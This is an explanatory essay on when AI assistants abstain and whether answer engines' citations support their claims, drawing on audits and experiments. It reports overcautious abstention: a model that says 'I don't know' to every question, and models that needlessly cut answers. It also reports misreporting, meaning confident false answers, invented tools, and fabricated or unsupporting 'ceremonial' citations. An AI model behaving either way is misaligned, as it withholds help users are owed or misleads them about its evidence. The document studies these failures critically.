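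The problem extends to agents, assistants that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 leading models on 263 pairs of tasks, each with one version the model should carry out and one it should leave alone. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should carry out and 59.1% of those they should leave alone. No model exceeded 60% on a measure combining the two.

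Models often fail to abstain even though they hold information indicating that they should. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten small and medium-sized open models. Just before each reply, they compared how strongly the model favoured its likeliest opening for an answer with how strongly it favoured its likeliest opening for a phrase such as "I don't know". The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones. The parts of the network that promote answering act early, while those that promote abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision.

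The researchers then trained a small program to decide, from the activity of these parts, whether the model should answer or abstain. Its decisions were correct 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own, and it reduced needless abstentions by a factor of 2.5. So a developer can sometimes reduce both false answers and needless refusals by making better use of information already in the model.

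### Training a model to abstain

A developer can also build the threshold rule into training. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A right answer scored 1, a wrong answer scored −1, and "I don't know" scored r, a value the researchers varied. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − (1 − p), so answering scores better on average than "I don't know" when p is greater than (1 + r)/2. Setting r to 0.3 therefore puts the threshold at 65%.

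With that reward, Qwen-3-4B's wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, but its right answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48%. The model declined to answer 41% of the questions and was right on 82% of those it did answer, so it had learned to withhold answers that were more likely to be wrong.

Whether it is worth giving up some right answers to avoid wrong ones depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. The untrained model, when offered an "I don't know" option, gave 65.4% right answers and 27.3% wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, the trained and untrained versions both score about 38 per 100 questions. If a wrong answer loses three points, the trained version scores 17 and the untrained one −17.

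The other model, Granite-3.3-2B, responded to the same reward by saying "I don't know" to every question. Granite got only 47% of the questions right before training, so if it could hardly tell its right answers from its wrong ones, saying "I don't know" every time was the best policy at a threshold of 65%. Training can't teach a model which questions to answer if the model has too little information to tell which of its answers are likely to be right.

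On open-ended mathematics problems, the reward alone failed for a different reason. Granite almost never answered "I don't know", so there were almost no such answers to reward. Jha and colleagues therefore first showed it examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the correct answers. After further training, wrong answers fell from 50% to 26% and right ones from 50% to 35%. The test sets held only about 100 questions, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

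A threshold fixed in training would be a problem for an assistant that answers all kinds of question. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model that takes the reward for abstaining from a one-sentence cue in its instructions, so someone can set the threshold when the model is in use. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) examines whether such training beats a simple filter that blocks answers below a chosen confidence. It distinguishes choosing answers better on one set of questions from abstaining reliably on new ones. This distinction is important for developers because a filter is cheaper and easier to inspect.

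### One remedy for several failures?

Ravikumar (2026) argues in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* that three seemingly unrelated failures all call for calibrated abstention, which means declining when well-founded confidence is too low. The first comes from Yin and colleagues, who found that training models to reason made them more likely to call software tools they didn't have. Training on school mathematics, which involved no tools, was enough to cause this.

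Suleymanov and colleagues had models revise passages that a program had flagged as sensitive. GPT-5 rewrote them and kept the answers useful, but smaller models cut their answers by 50% to 73%. Bastounis and colleagues proved a theorem about systems that treat differently worded versions of a question alike. If such a system always answers, it must give infinitely many false answers to some kinds of problem, including some in basic arithmetic. It can avoid this only by computing when to say "I don't know".

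Ravikumar says a single change to how models work would refute him if it fixed three failures at once without any form of abstention. The failures are the invented tools, the cut answers and the damage that reasoning training does to abstention. He uses the last of these in place of the theorem because no experiment can overturn a theorem.

He deserves credit for naming such a condition, but it is too hard to meet. If each of the three failures had its own fix, nobody would need a shared remedy, yet his claim would still formally stand. The second failure is also a poor fit because, as he acknowledges, those models held back due to a rule about sensitive content, not a lack of knowledge. The case for abstention is stronger when a model lacks a fact or a tool.

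His further claim, that models won't fully overcome the problem until the main rankings reward abstention, is easier to test. He would withdraw it if post-training alone brought errors below 10% on a suitable test of unanswerable questions. The recent gains on AA-Omniscience don't settle whether he is right, because developers made them while a prominent ranking was already penalising errors. Version 4.2 of Artificial Analysis's general intelligence index included AA-Omniscience.

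### What silence costs

A model that abstains often does not necessarily abstain on the right questions. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with an option to abstain. When the correct answer was among the choices, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Claude models abstained on 36% to 49% of questions, and ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63%. Some of those abstentions were sensible, since a model may not know which choice is correct. But when the researchers replaced the correct answer with a wrong one, abstention rose by only about 5 percentage points on average. Most of the difference between the models therefore reflects how readily each one abstains in general, not how it responds to the particular question.

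Caution can also lose customers. Users notice every refusal but not the false answers they avoided. The reward model that Zhou and colleagues examined gave hedged statements lower scores, and a plain "I don't know" may please people even less. If only one developer raises its threshold for answering, it may lose users to a rival whose system answers more confidently, which would leave those users worse informed. A company might hesitate for this reason, but that doesn't excuse building an assistant that guesses freely about medicines. The risk of losing users is also a reason to adopt shared tests, which let a careful developer show the false answers its system's refusals prevented.

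Saying "I don't know" often does harm that the threshold rule so far leaves out. Suppose the tenant must give notice today and has nobody else to ask, so that getting no answer scores −1. With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, answering is now better when p − 3 × (1 − p) > −1, which means p > 0.5. The assistant should now give the 60% answer that it should have withheld at a threshold of 75%, and state how uncertain it is.

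People with the fewest alternatives lose the most when a system declines to answer, and they may also be the ones it declines most often. Ravikumar gives the example of a model that abstains on medical questions in Swahili because it does badly in that language. Abstaining is better than guessing, but a single overall abstention rate would hide how often Swahili speakers get no answer. He proposes that developers report, for each group, how often the model abstains and how often it is right when it does answer, on questions of similar difficulty. If the model abstains more often for one group even though its answers to that group are just as reliable, the developer has withheld help without good reason.

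When an assistant declines to answer, the user loses much less if it also says something useful. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a model with three billion parameters, small by current standards, to decline unanswerable questions and then explain what was missing. The model matched or beat much larger models that had no such training. An assistant could tell the tenant that it can't give her notice period without knowing where she lives and what her lease says, and that the lease probably states the period, so she would know where to look.

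### Setting the threshold for trivia and for drug doses

If a wrong answer in a pub quiz is a tenth as bad as a right one is good, the confidence threshold t is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%, and the assistant should nearly always guess. If a wrong drug dose is 99 times as bad as a right one is good, t is 99%. Kalai and colleagues make the same point by comparing an invented meaning for an acronym with a false figure for the number of people a lift can carry. They note that the Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave, ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking requires some penalty for wrong answers but allows any threshold above zero.

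Users know most about their own stakes, but they seldom state them, and someone who doesn't realise that a dose is dangerous can't ask for extra care. Deployers know the setting. If the developer lets them set how confident a system must be before it answers, a pharmacy can choose a high threshold for its chatbot and a games company a low one. Developers know how the model performs, and they can't avoid choosing a threshold, because letting a model always answer sets the threshold at zero.

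The developer should therefore set a default confidence threshold for answering, make it higher for more dangerous subjects, and publish it. Deployers could raise it for their own setting. Users could ask for a best guess when an error would harm only them, as long as the assistant labels it as a guess. Ravikumar suggests that rankings report scores at many thresholds instead of one, so that a hospital and a games company could each find the result relevant to them. A ranking that reports scores only at a high threshold might put a model that never answers at the top.

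Even a carefully chosen confidence threshold may offer little protection against wrong drug doses. In the test on invented financial documents, GPT-5.6 Sol was far more confident than its accuracy justified, so a filter set at 95% could have let many false answers through. Until a developer has shown that its model is right about 99% of the time when it reports 99% confidence on questions about medicines, the assistant should take the dose from a current reference work and show the user the passage, or decline to answer.

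## Do the cited sources support the answers?

Showing the tenant a source protects her only if the source supports the answer. Many assistants now search the web before they reply and put links after their sentences. Answer engines are search products that write their own answers from the pages they retrieve and cite those pages. Examples include Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its ordinary search results. Often nobody has checked the links, although they look like footnotes in a carefully edited book.

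### From the question to the link

When the tenant asks how much notice she must give, the engine turns her question into search terms and collects pages. It selects the passages that look most relevant and adds them to the model's input along with her question. The model then writes an answer, and the system links parts of it to pages. Any of these steps can fail.

Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) describes a test in which *Wired* asked several AI platforms about the United States' capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Some gave wildly inaccurate answers, although these tools can look up the news.

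A search can also return poor pages. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a syndicated New York Times article from 2026, reports that Google's overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, although the museum opened in May 1986. Of the overview's three links, one led to a Facebook post with no opening date, another to a travel blog with inexact information, and the third to a Wikipedia page that gave both years.

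The model can misread even a good source. Google's overview linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which lists Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but said there was no record of his induction. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that, when asked about the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, Google found the right tourism site but named the Neuse River instead of the Little River.

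Some systems add citations after writing the text. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes two such designs. In one, the model answers from memory and the system then searches for pages that agree. In the other, the model reads some pages and writes an answer without links, and the system then searches again for support and may find different pages. Links added in either way can't record where the answer came from. Only links that the model writes along with the sentences can do that, and even those may not.

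Finally, a system can merge two people or firms into one, as Bing's assistant did with Boris Johnson and Donald Trump. The same kind of error affected the two publishers who took Google to court in Germany. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the overviews mixed up facts about the publishers with facts about other companies that really were dubious. Google answered that its overviews reflect information already on the web, but the model added the connection between the publishers and those companies, which none of the linked pages made.

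Errors that merge two people or things into one are hard to spot because the cited page may contain nearly every word of the false sentence. For example, two dentists called Anna Keller might work in Leeds and Bristol, and the Bristol one might lose her licence. If an overview tells patients in Leeds that "Anna Keller lost her licence" and links to a report about the Bristol dentist, a quick reader will find the name and the event on the page and conclude that the citation is sound.

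### Correct, supported and derived

Suppose the engine tells the tenant "two months" and links to a government page. The answer is correct if she has to give two months' notice. It is supported if the page gives that period for leases like hers. It is derived from the page if the model took the figure from there, instead of generating it from its training and then finding a page with the same figure.

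Wallat and colleagues use "citation correctness" to mean that the cited page supports the statement. They call a citation "faithful" only if the page also helped to cause the statement. The duty of source faithfulness concerns only support, so it requires what they call "correctness".

An answer can be supported by its source, and derived from it, and still be false. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post about an invented hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota and put himself first in a list of ten competitors. A day later he asked Google for the best hot-dog-eating technology journalists. According to the Miami Herald article, Google placed him first and cited his victory, which matched its source. An answer can also be true but unsupported, as when an engine gives the right date for a battle but links to a page about a different battle.

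It is harder to observe whether a model derived its answer from the cited page, because the answer looks the same if the model only matched it to the page afterwards. Wallat and colleagues tested for this in Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. They gave it real search questions, each with five passages from Wikipedia. After each answer, they took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of another passage, without any context that would justify citing that passage. Then they asked the question again.

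When researchers added the phrase to a random passage, the model cited that passage for the phrase in 12% of cases. The figure was 57% for passages the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else.

Wallat and colleagues say that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but their experiment doesn't support so broad a claim. The 57% is a share of doctored passages, not of the model's ordinary citations, and a relevant passage about penguins that ends with "Emperor penguin" may look like real evidence. The result does suggest that this model often chose its links by matching words. They acknowledge that testing one model on one set of questions can't show how common the behaviour is.

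How much it matters that an answer was derived from its cited source depends on whether the reader can check that source. A solicitor may remember a rule, then look up the statute and cite it, and her client loses nothing if the statute confirms what she remembered. But a system that answers first and searches later may look for pages that agree with its answer and pass over one that contradicts it. Wallat and colleagues also point to law and medicine, where the documents can be too complex for a simple check, so readers have to rely on the process that produced the answer. The tenant can read the one sentence she needs on a government page, so it is enough for her that the sentence is there.

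### Citation recall and citation precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two measures of support. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that are fully supported by their citations. A rater tests each statement by putting "according to the cited pages" in front of it and asking whether an ordinary reader would agree. A statement with no citation counts as unsupported. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statements they are attached to.

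A hypothetical answer has 10 statements and 12 citations. Seven of the statements have one citation each, which fully supports them. The eighth, that cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol, has two citations, one for each half. The remaining two statements have three irrelevant citations between them. Eight of the 10 statements are fully supported, so recall is 80%. Nine of the 12 citations count as support, so precision is 75%. The two cycling citations count because together they support the whole statement and neither does so alone. If the engine had cited only the page on heart health, that citation would not have counted.

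An engine can score well on one measure and badly on the other. If it cited a source for only one of its 10 statements, and the source supported that statement, its precision would be 100% and its recall 10%. If it attached hundreds of pages to every statement, its recall might be high, but readers would struggle to find the few useful citations.

### Audits from 2023 to 2025

Liu and colleagues at Stanford University put 1,450 questions to each of four answer engines in February and March 2023. The questions included old Google searches, new posts from a Reddit forum and essay topics from the entrance exam of an Oxford college. Thirty-four trained crowdworkers read the answers and the pages they cited. On average, 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). Perplexity had the highest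 recall, at 68.7%, and YouChat the lowest, at 11.1%, while Bing Chat had the highest precision, at 89.5%. A programme at Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organisation, helped fund the work, and Amazon Web Services helped pay for the crowdworkers.

The raters tended to find answers more helpful when the citations were worse. Bing Chat had the best citation precision and the lowest helpfulness rating, while YouChat had the worst precision and the highest rating. Four engines are too few to establish a general rule, but Liu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Bing Chat often copied sentences from its sources, which kept the citations accurate even when the sentences didn't answer the question. Asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied material about biological evolution. A developer that trains a model on helpfulness ratings alone may therefore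 make the model's citations worse.

Two years later, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University ran a simpler test of whether a tool could find the source of a passage. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported the results in March 2025. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave an excerpt from each article to eight tools, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in all. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results.

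The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity got 37% wrong and Grok 3 94%. Grok 3 linked to error pages in 154 of its 200 answers. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers. Content deals with publishers didn't guarantee better results. ChatGPT correctly identified only one of ten excerpts from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, whose owner had a deal with OpenAI.

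OpenAI replied that it had worked with partners to make its citations more accurate, and Microsoft said that it respects publishers' instructions to web crawlers. Neither company addressed the findings. The researchers accept that few people use chatbots this way, and they ran each query once, although the answers vary between attempts. The test also didn't measure recall or precision, since the tools weren't writing answers that needed support. It did find links that didn't open, which a developer could detect without having to interpret any text.

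The largest audit of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a European Broadcasting Union (EBU) report on a project that the BBC helped to lead. Twenty-two public media organisations in 18 countries questioned ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Journalists assessed 2,709 answers that the free versions gave in May and June 2025. EBU and BBC researchers report that 31% of the answers had significant problems with sources. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. The 31% includes answers that gave no source at all, so it isn't directly comparable with Liu and colleagues' figures.

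The journalists found several kinds of failure. Gemini attributed a claim to Radio France, but its link led to a *Telegraph* video that contained none of the information. The claim came from a satirical programme, but Gemini reported it as fact. In an answer about the name "Gulf of America", Perplexity listed nine articles by the Belgian broadcaster VRT, including a 2012 report on a mumps outbreak. Some assistants invented links to broadcasters' websites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers who followed such links on divisive topics would think it had quietly deleted articles. Reviewers at the Finnish broadcaster Yle described "ceremonial citations", which give an impression of thorough research but don't support the claims.

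These broadcasters compete with assistants for readers and were judging how assistants treated their own work, so they had an interest in the result. They also told the assistants to use their material where possible, which may have produced some of the false attributions. Still, they recorded some improvement. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in mid-2025. The assistants have changed since then, and *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a page by the participating broadcaster DW, mentions plans to look for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

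### Google's AI Overviews in 2026

The AI company Oumi carried out a more recent audit for the New York Times. It searched Google for the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA, first in October 2025, when the Gemini 2 model handled the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after Google upgraded to Gemini 3. The share of correct overviews rose from 85% to 91%. The newspaper also reported that the links did not fully support 37% of the correct answers in October and 56% in February.

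Webb (2026) explains the method in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. A program captured each overview and copied the passages its links pointed to. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged whether the overview had answered the question correctly, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, judged whether the passages supported each claim. Oumi could assess 1,609 of the Gemini 3 overviews. It found 630 (39%) correct and fully supported, and 842 (52%) correct but with at least one unsupported claim. By this count, 57% of the correct overviews lacked full support.

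The comparison between the two models covers only the 158 questions for which Oumi had usable overviews from both. Between the two rounds, the share of overviews that were correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%, while the share that were correct but partly unsupported rose from 37% to 56%. The newspaper's two figures therefore seem to be shares of all 158 overviews, not just the correct ones. Among the correct overviews, the partly unsupported share rose from about 42% to about 60%. On either calculation, the links supported Google's answers less well, even though the answers became more accurate.

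An overview fails this test if a single claim lacks support, so the share of overviews that pass is lower than the share of claims that are supported. The linked passages supported 67% of the 4,876 claims in the Gemini 3 overviews. Each overview contained about three claims, and if each claim had an independent 67% chance of support, only about 30% of overviews would be fully supported. A user who needs just one fact from an overview is therefore more likely to find it supported than the share of passing overviews suggests.

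Oumi also checked only the passages the links pointed to, so it may have missed support elsewhere on the same page. It left out overviews with other kinds of links. Oumi sells tools for building models like its checker, so it benefits from publicity about unsupported answers.

Google told the newspaper that the analysis had "serious holes", because SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't resemble what people search for. As The Decoder explains, OpenAI built SimpleQA from questions that at least one AI model had answered wrongly, so errors will be more common than in everyday use. Webb replies that Gemini's accuracy differs by only about three percentage points between SimpleQA and a corrected version that Google made. That doesn't show that links would support ordinary answers equally badly. But mistakes in the answer key can't explain the missing support, because they don't affect whether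 a linked passage contains a claim.

### Is an unsupported citation worse than none?

In the German case, the court rejected Google's argument that people could check the linked sources for themselves. One might make a related argument that a bad link is harmless, since a user who opens it will see that it doesn't support the answer, a warning she wouldn't get from an answer with no link.

The argument depends on how the link changes people's behaviour. Suppose 100 tenants receive the wrong answer "one month". Without a link, 40 of them look further and discover the error. With a link to an irrelevant page, only 20 open it or look elsewhere, and all 20 discover the error, so 20 more tenants are left with a false belief. If the link had led 60 to look and discover the error, 20 fewer tenants would have been left with a false belief than without a link.

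These numbers are invented, but the little evidence there is points towards the first case. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people from one university use Copilot in Microsoft's Edge browser to look up information and plan a trip. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy, but the participants didn't feel a need to check the citations. The study is small, but it fits with how seldom people open the sources under AI answers.

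An unsupported citation also harms users who check it. If the answer is right but the link leads to the wrong page, a careful tenant will spend time looking for a figure that isn't there and may then reject the correct answer, while a tenant who doesn't check will accept it because it has a link.

Errors in an AI answer can also harm the publisher it cites. In BBC research that the EBU and BBC cite, 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors. An answer that neither names nor links to the publisher would not create that risk.

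A citation that doesn't support its claim is therefore usually worse than none. A page that covers part of the claim may still bring the reader close to the answer. An engine can offer such a page honestly by labeling it related reading and placing it below the text, where it doesn't appear to support a particular sentence.

Developers should still link to sources. If they owed users only high precision, they could meet that duty by citing almost nothing, so recall has to count too. But they owe users a source above all for the statements users are likely to act on. Liu and colleagues want a source for every statement about the world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. An example from Wallat and colleagues shows the weakness of this rule. When asked how long a character in a novel spends in a coma, a model cited three documents for the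 novel's title, which was already in the question, and none for the answer, "three months".

### What the duty requires

For source faithfulness, the cited page must exist, be about the right person, firm or place, and support the whole statement. If it supports only part, the engine should shorten the statement or cite another source for the rest. If no source supports the statement, the engine should drop it or make clear that it has no source. Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model that answers from memory should cite itself or omit the citation.

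Developers have little excuse for some of these errors, because they are easy to check for. A program can open every link before the answer appears and remove any that don't work. It can also compare quotations with the source. The EBU and BBC examined 1,053 answers that contained quotations and found significant errors in the quotations in 12% of them. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot. A simple text comparison would have caught the error in a Perplexity answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, which quoted a union leader as objecting to "drastic pay reductions" when her words in the cited article were "savage pay cuts".

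Quotation would not have exposed the error in ChatGPT's answer about a minerals deal. The quoted words were in the source, but ChatGPT attributed them to President Zelensky instead of Ukraine's economy minister. Nor would quotation have helped when Gemini treated a satirical programme as news. It makes an answer easier to verify, but the system still has to identify who is speaking and whether they are serious.

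To check a paraphrase, a developer needs a second model that reads the source and decides whether it implies the statement. People at Oumi compared their own verdicts on 25 correct overviews with those of HallOumi, a program that detects unsupported claims. They found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. For such a program, this would normally mean that it raised no false alarms and missed a few real problems.

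If those rates held in everyday use, removing every flagged claim would make the overviews much more reliable. About 33 of every 100 claims in Google's overviews lacked support in the linked passages. A checker that missed 3% of those would miss about one, so users would see 68 claims, only one of them unsupported. But 25 overviews are too few to establish such low error rates. A checker that raised a false alarm in one overview out of ten would still have a 7% chance of raising none in 25. Removing a third of the claims would also deprive users of some true information.

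A checker needs the full claim to judge whether a source supports it. Wallat and colleagues point out that a citation often follows a single word or short phrase, and that the full claim depends on the rest of the answer. In the example of the two dentists, "lost her licence" passes if the checker compares only those words with the page. It correctly fails if the system first expands the claim to "Anna Keller, the dentist in Leeds, lost her licence". Developers should therefore test their checkers on people and companies with similar names, where a mistake can ruin somebody's reputation.

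More precise references help users check answers faster. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that answers policy questions from a library of more than 4,000 World Bank reports. Its links open the cited page with the relevant passage highlighted, and when the library can't support an answer, it says that it doesn't know and suggests another way to ask. More than 2,200 people in 116 countries used it over five months, and the researchers, most of whom work at the World Bank, associate regular use with saving 2.4 to 3.9 hours a week. In interviews, users said that page references helped them decide how far to trust the assistant. These results are about usefulness and trust, so they don't show how often the highlighted passage supports the claim.

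A link to an exact passage does not guarantee that the passage supports the claim. The overviews that Oumi examined linked to particular passages, but a third of their claims had no support there. Exact links do make such failures easier to find, because an examiner can compare one sentence with one passage instead of searching a whole website. Developers could check a sample of their own answers this way and publish recall and precision for each language and subject. The EBU and BBC ask for regular results by language and market, which would let a hospital or a broadcaster see how an engine performs on the questions its own users ask.

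## Which interfaces lead people to check answers?

The tenant can check what the assistant told her about her notice period. She can read her lease, look up the law or ring an advice line. But checking takes time, and a check is worth making only when

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss > cost of the check

Suppose 5% of the assistant's answers about leases are wrong, a check catches 80% of the errors, and each error a user misses costs her $100. A check then saves her an average of $4 (0.05 × 0.80 × $100). If her time is worth $30 an hour, a one-minute check costs $0.50 and is worth making, but a ten-minute check costs $5 and is not.

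The design of the screen affects several parts of this calculation. A link that opens at the right sentence shortens the check. A link to an irrelevant page lowers the chance of catching an error, and if that chance falls to 20%, the check is worth only $1. If the assistant marks doubtful answers, she can concentrate on checking those. If it marks 20 answers in 100, including 4 of the 5 wrong ones, checking a marked answer is worth $16 and checking any other is worth $1. Even the ten-minute check is then worth more than the cost of her time for a marked answer.

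The tenant also has to guess the error rate. If she thinks only 1% of the answers are wrong, she will value a check at $0.80 and skip one that takes two minutes, although it is actually worth $4.

*Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that people using older decision aids often couldn't check the advice before they had to act, whereas chatbot users can look a fact up elsewhere, ask again or ask for the reasoning. Checking can still take a lot of work, as Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) show in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*. A lawyer can reject an invented case as soon as she fails to find it. If the case is real but doesn't support the claim, she has to read it, decide whether the passage is part of the ruling or only a passing remark, and confirm that it is still good law.

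### How often people check

Google users rarely open the sources linked in an AI summary. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used browsing records from 900 American adults who had agreed to install a tracking app. They made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025, and 18% of these produced an AI summary. When a page had a summary, they clicked a link inside it on 1% of visits and an ordinary search result on 8%. When a page had no summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits. They ended their browsing session on 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

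The true share of clicks inside summaries may be a little higher, because the researchers could match only the first three links in each one. The comparison with ordinary pages is also observational, and the two groups of searches differed from the start. Google showed summaries for 53% of searches of ten words or more but only 8% of one- or two-word searches. Many people who didn't click also had no good reason to, since an error about a film's release date, for example, does almost no harm. Still, if 99 visitors in 100 don't open a link, it can directly protect very few of them.

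Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message, from two public collections of conversations. In 368,644 of these pairs, the answer contained a checkable claim or recommendation. Users visibly questioned 28.7% of those answers, either by asking for support ("What is your source?") or by disputing them.

That figure can't show how often people check answers overall, because the records leave out clicks and outside searches and include only conversations that people chose to share. A language model sorted the replies, and one person reviewed a sample of those it classed as questioning.

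The answers gave users little to check. About 32% contained wording that appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a written-out web address. Part of this gap comes from the records. In the released Perplexity conversations, about 40% of the answers that seemed to cite a source had no source attached, though users may have seen links in some of them. The wording detector also flagged some answers that did not appeal to authority. Even after a rough correction for these errors, appeals to authority outnumbered web addresses by about 16 to 1.

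When an answer expressed uncertainty, the ratio of users who asked for support to users who carried on was only about 10% higher. The conversation itself mattered more. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help than when they wanted help with writing, perhaps because people can quickly and easily spot an error when code doesn't run.

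### Catching errors without losing good answers

An interface can reduce overreliance without helping people judge answers. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on lawyers' use of AI, distinguishes these effects by how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output.

Suppose an assistant answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. Users accept 90% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones, which comes to 81 right answers and 7 wrong ones. A new warning lowers both rates by 20 percentage points, so users now accept 63 right answers and 5 wrong ones. A designer who measures only overreliance would call the warning a success, even though users reject nine more right answers for each additional wrong one they reject. A better design might lower acceptance of wrong answers to 50% while lowering acceptance of right ones only to 88%.

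Many proposed remedies may, like that warning, make people rely less on all answers, including correct ones. Experiments can test for this only if they include both right and wrong answers and report how much people rely on each.

### Saying "I'm not sure"

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how 404 people responded to an AI assistant's expressions of doubt. Participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources, including the web. Three groups also saw the assistant's answers, adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, which were right on four questions and wrong on four. A fourth group had no assistant. In the first group, half of the assistant's answers began in the first person, with words such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In the second, half began impersonally, with words such as "It's unclear, but it seems". The third group saw answers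 that expressed no doubt.

When the assistant expressed no doubt, people agreed with it an estimated 80.9% of the time and got 63.9% of the questions right. When it expressed doubt in the first person, agreement fell to 74.8% and accuracy rose to 72.8%. Half of the assistant's answers were right, so accuracy would not have changed if people had simply become less likely to agree with every answer, right or wrong. The improvement suggests that they rejected mainly wrong answers. Doubt expressed impersonally also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but by amounts that could be due to chance.

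This result is surprising because Kim and colleagues had placed the expressions of doubt at random, on right and wrong answers alike. Any benefit must therefore have come from what participants did next. In the first-person group, people reported searching the web for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. Yet they were about equally accurate on both kinds, so seeing some doubt may have made them more careful with all the answers.

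First-person doubt also made participants less willing to use the system. They rated their willingness at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for those who saw no doubt expressed. Impersonal doubt did not have this effect. A company that chose its wording by customer satisfaction might therefore pick a version with less evidence behind it.

People without the assistant got 74.2% of the questions right, at least as many as any group that had it, and spent less time on each one. About 93% of their answers drew on their own web searches, compared with 19% for people who saw the assistant's answers with no expressed doubt. This shows how readily people stop searching once they have an answer. It doesn't show that assistants generally leave people worse informed, because this one was wrong half the time, which is far worse than current products.

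The exact wording also matters. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues with an imaginary assistant, 4% of participants chose to rely on a reply that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% on "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% on "I am certain it's". Expressing doubt had a much weaker effect in the medical experiment, where people saw a full answer with reasons and links instead of a few opening words. Developers therefore can't assume a phrase will have the same effect in a new setting.

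### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Assistants usually give reasons with their answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), which reports an experiment with 308 people, found that these reasons mostly made answers more convincing, although they could help readers find mistakes. Each participant answered eight factual questions with help from an invented assistant called Theta, which was right on half of them. The researchers picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

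The first two columns of figures below show how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The last two show how often they would give the correct answer, first with Theta right half the time, as in the experiment, and then with a version right 90% of the time. The last column is a projection that assumes people would treat the more accurate version the same way.

| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Correct in the experiment | Correct if Theta were 90% accurate |
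|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. Sources alone made people more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones, so they did best in the experiment. Explanations look better than sources in the last column because people gain more from believing an assistant that is usually right. If 900 of 1,000 answers were right, people shown only sources would accept about 15 fewer wrong answers than people shown only explanations, but also about 43 fewer right ones. Showing sources instead of explanations would then be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer were at least about three times as bad as rejecting a right one.

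Developers can provide both explanations and sources. Adding sources to answers with explanations made people slightly more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

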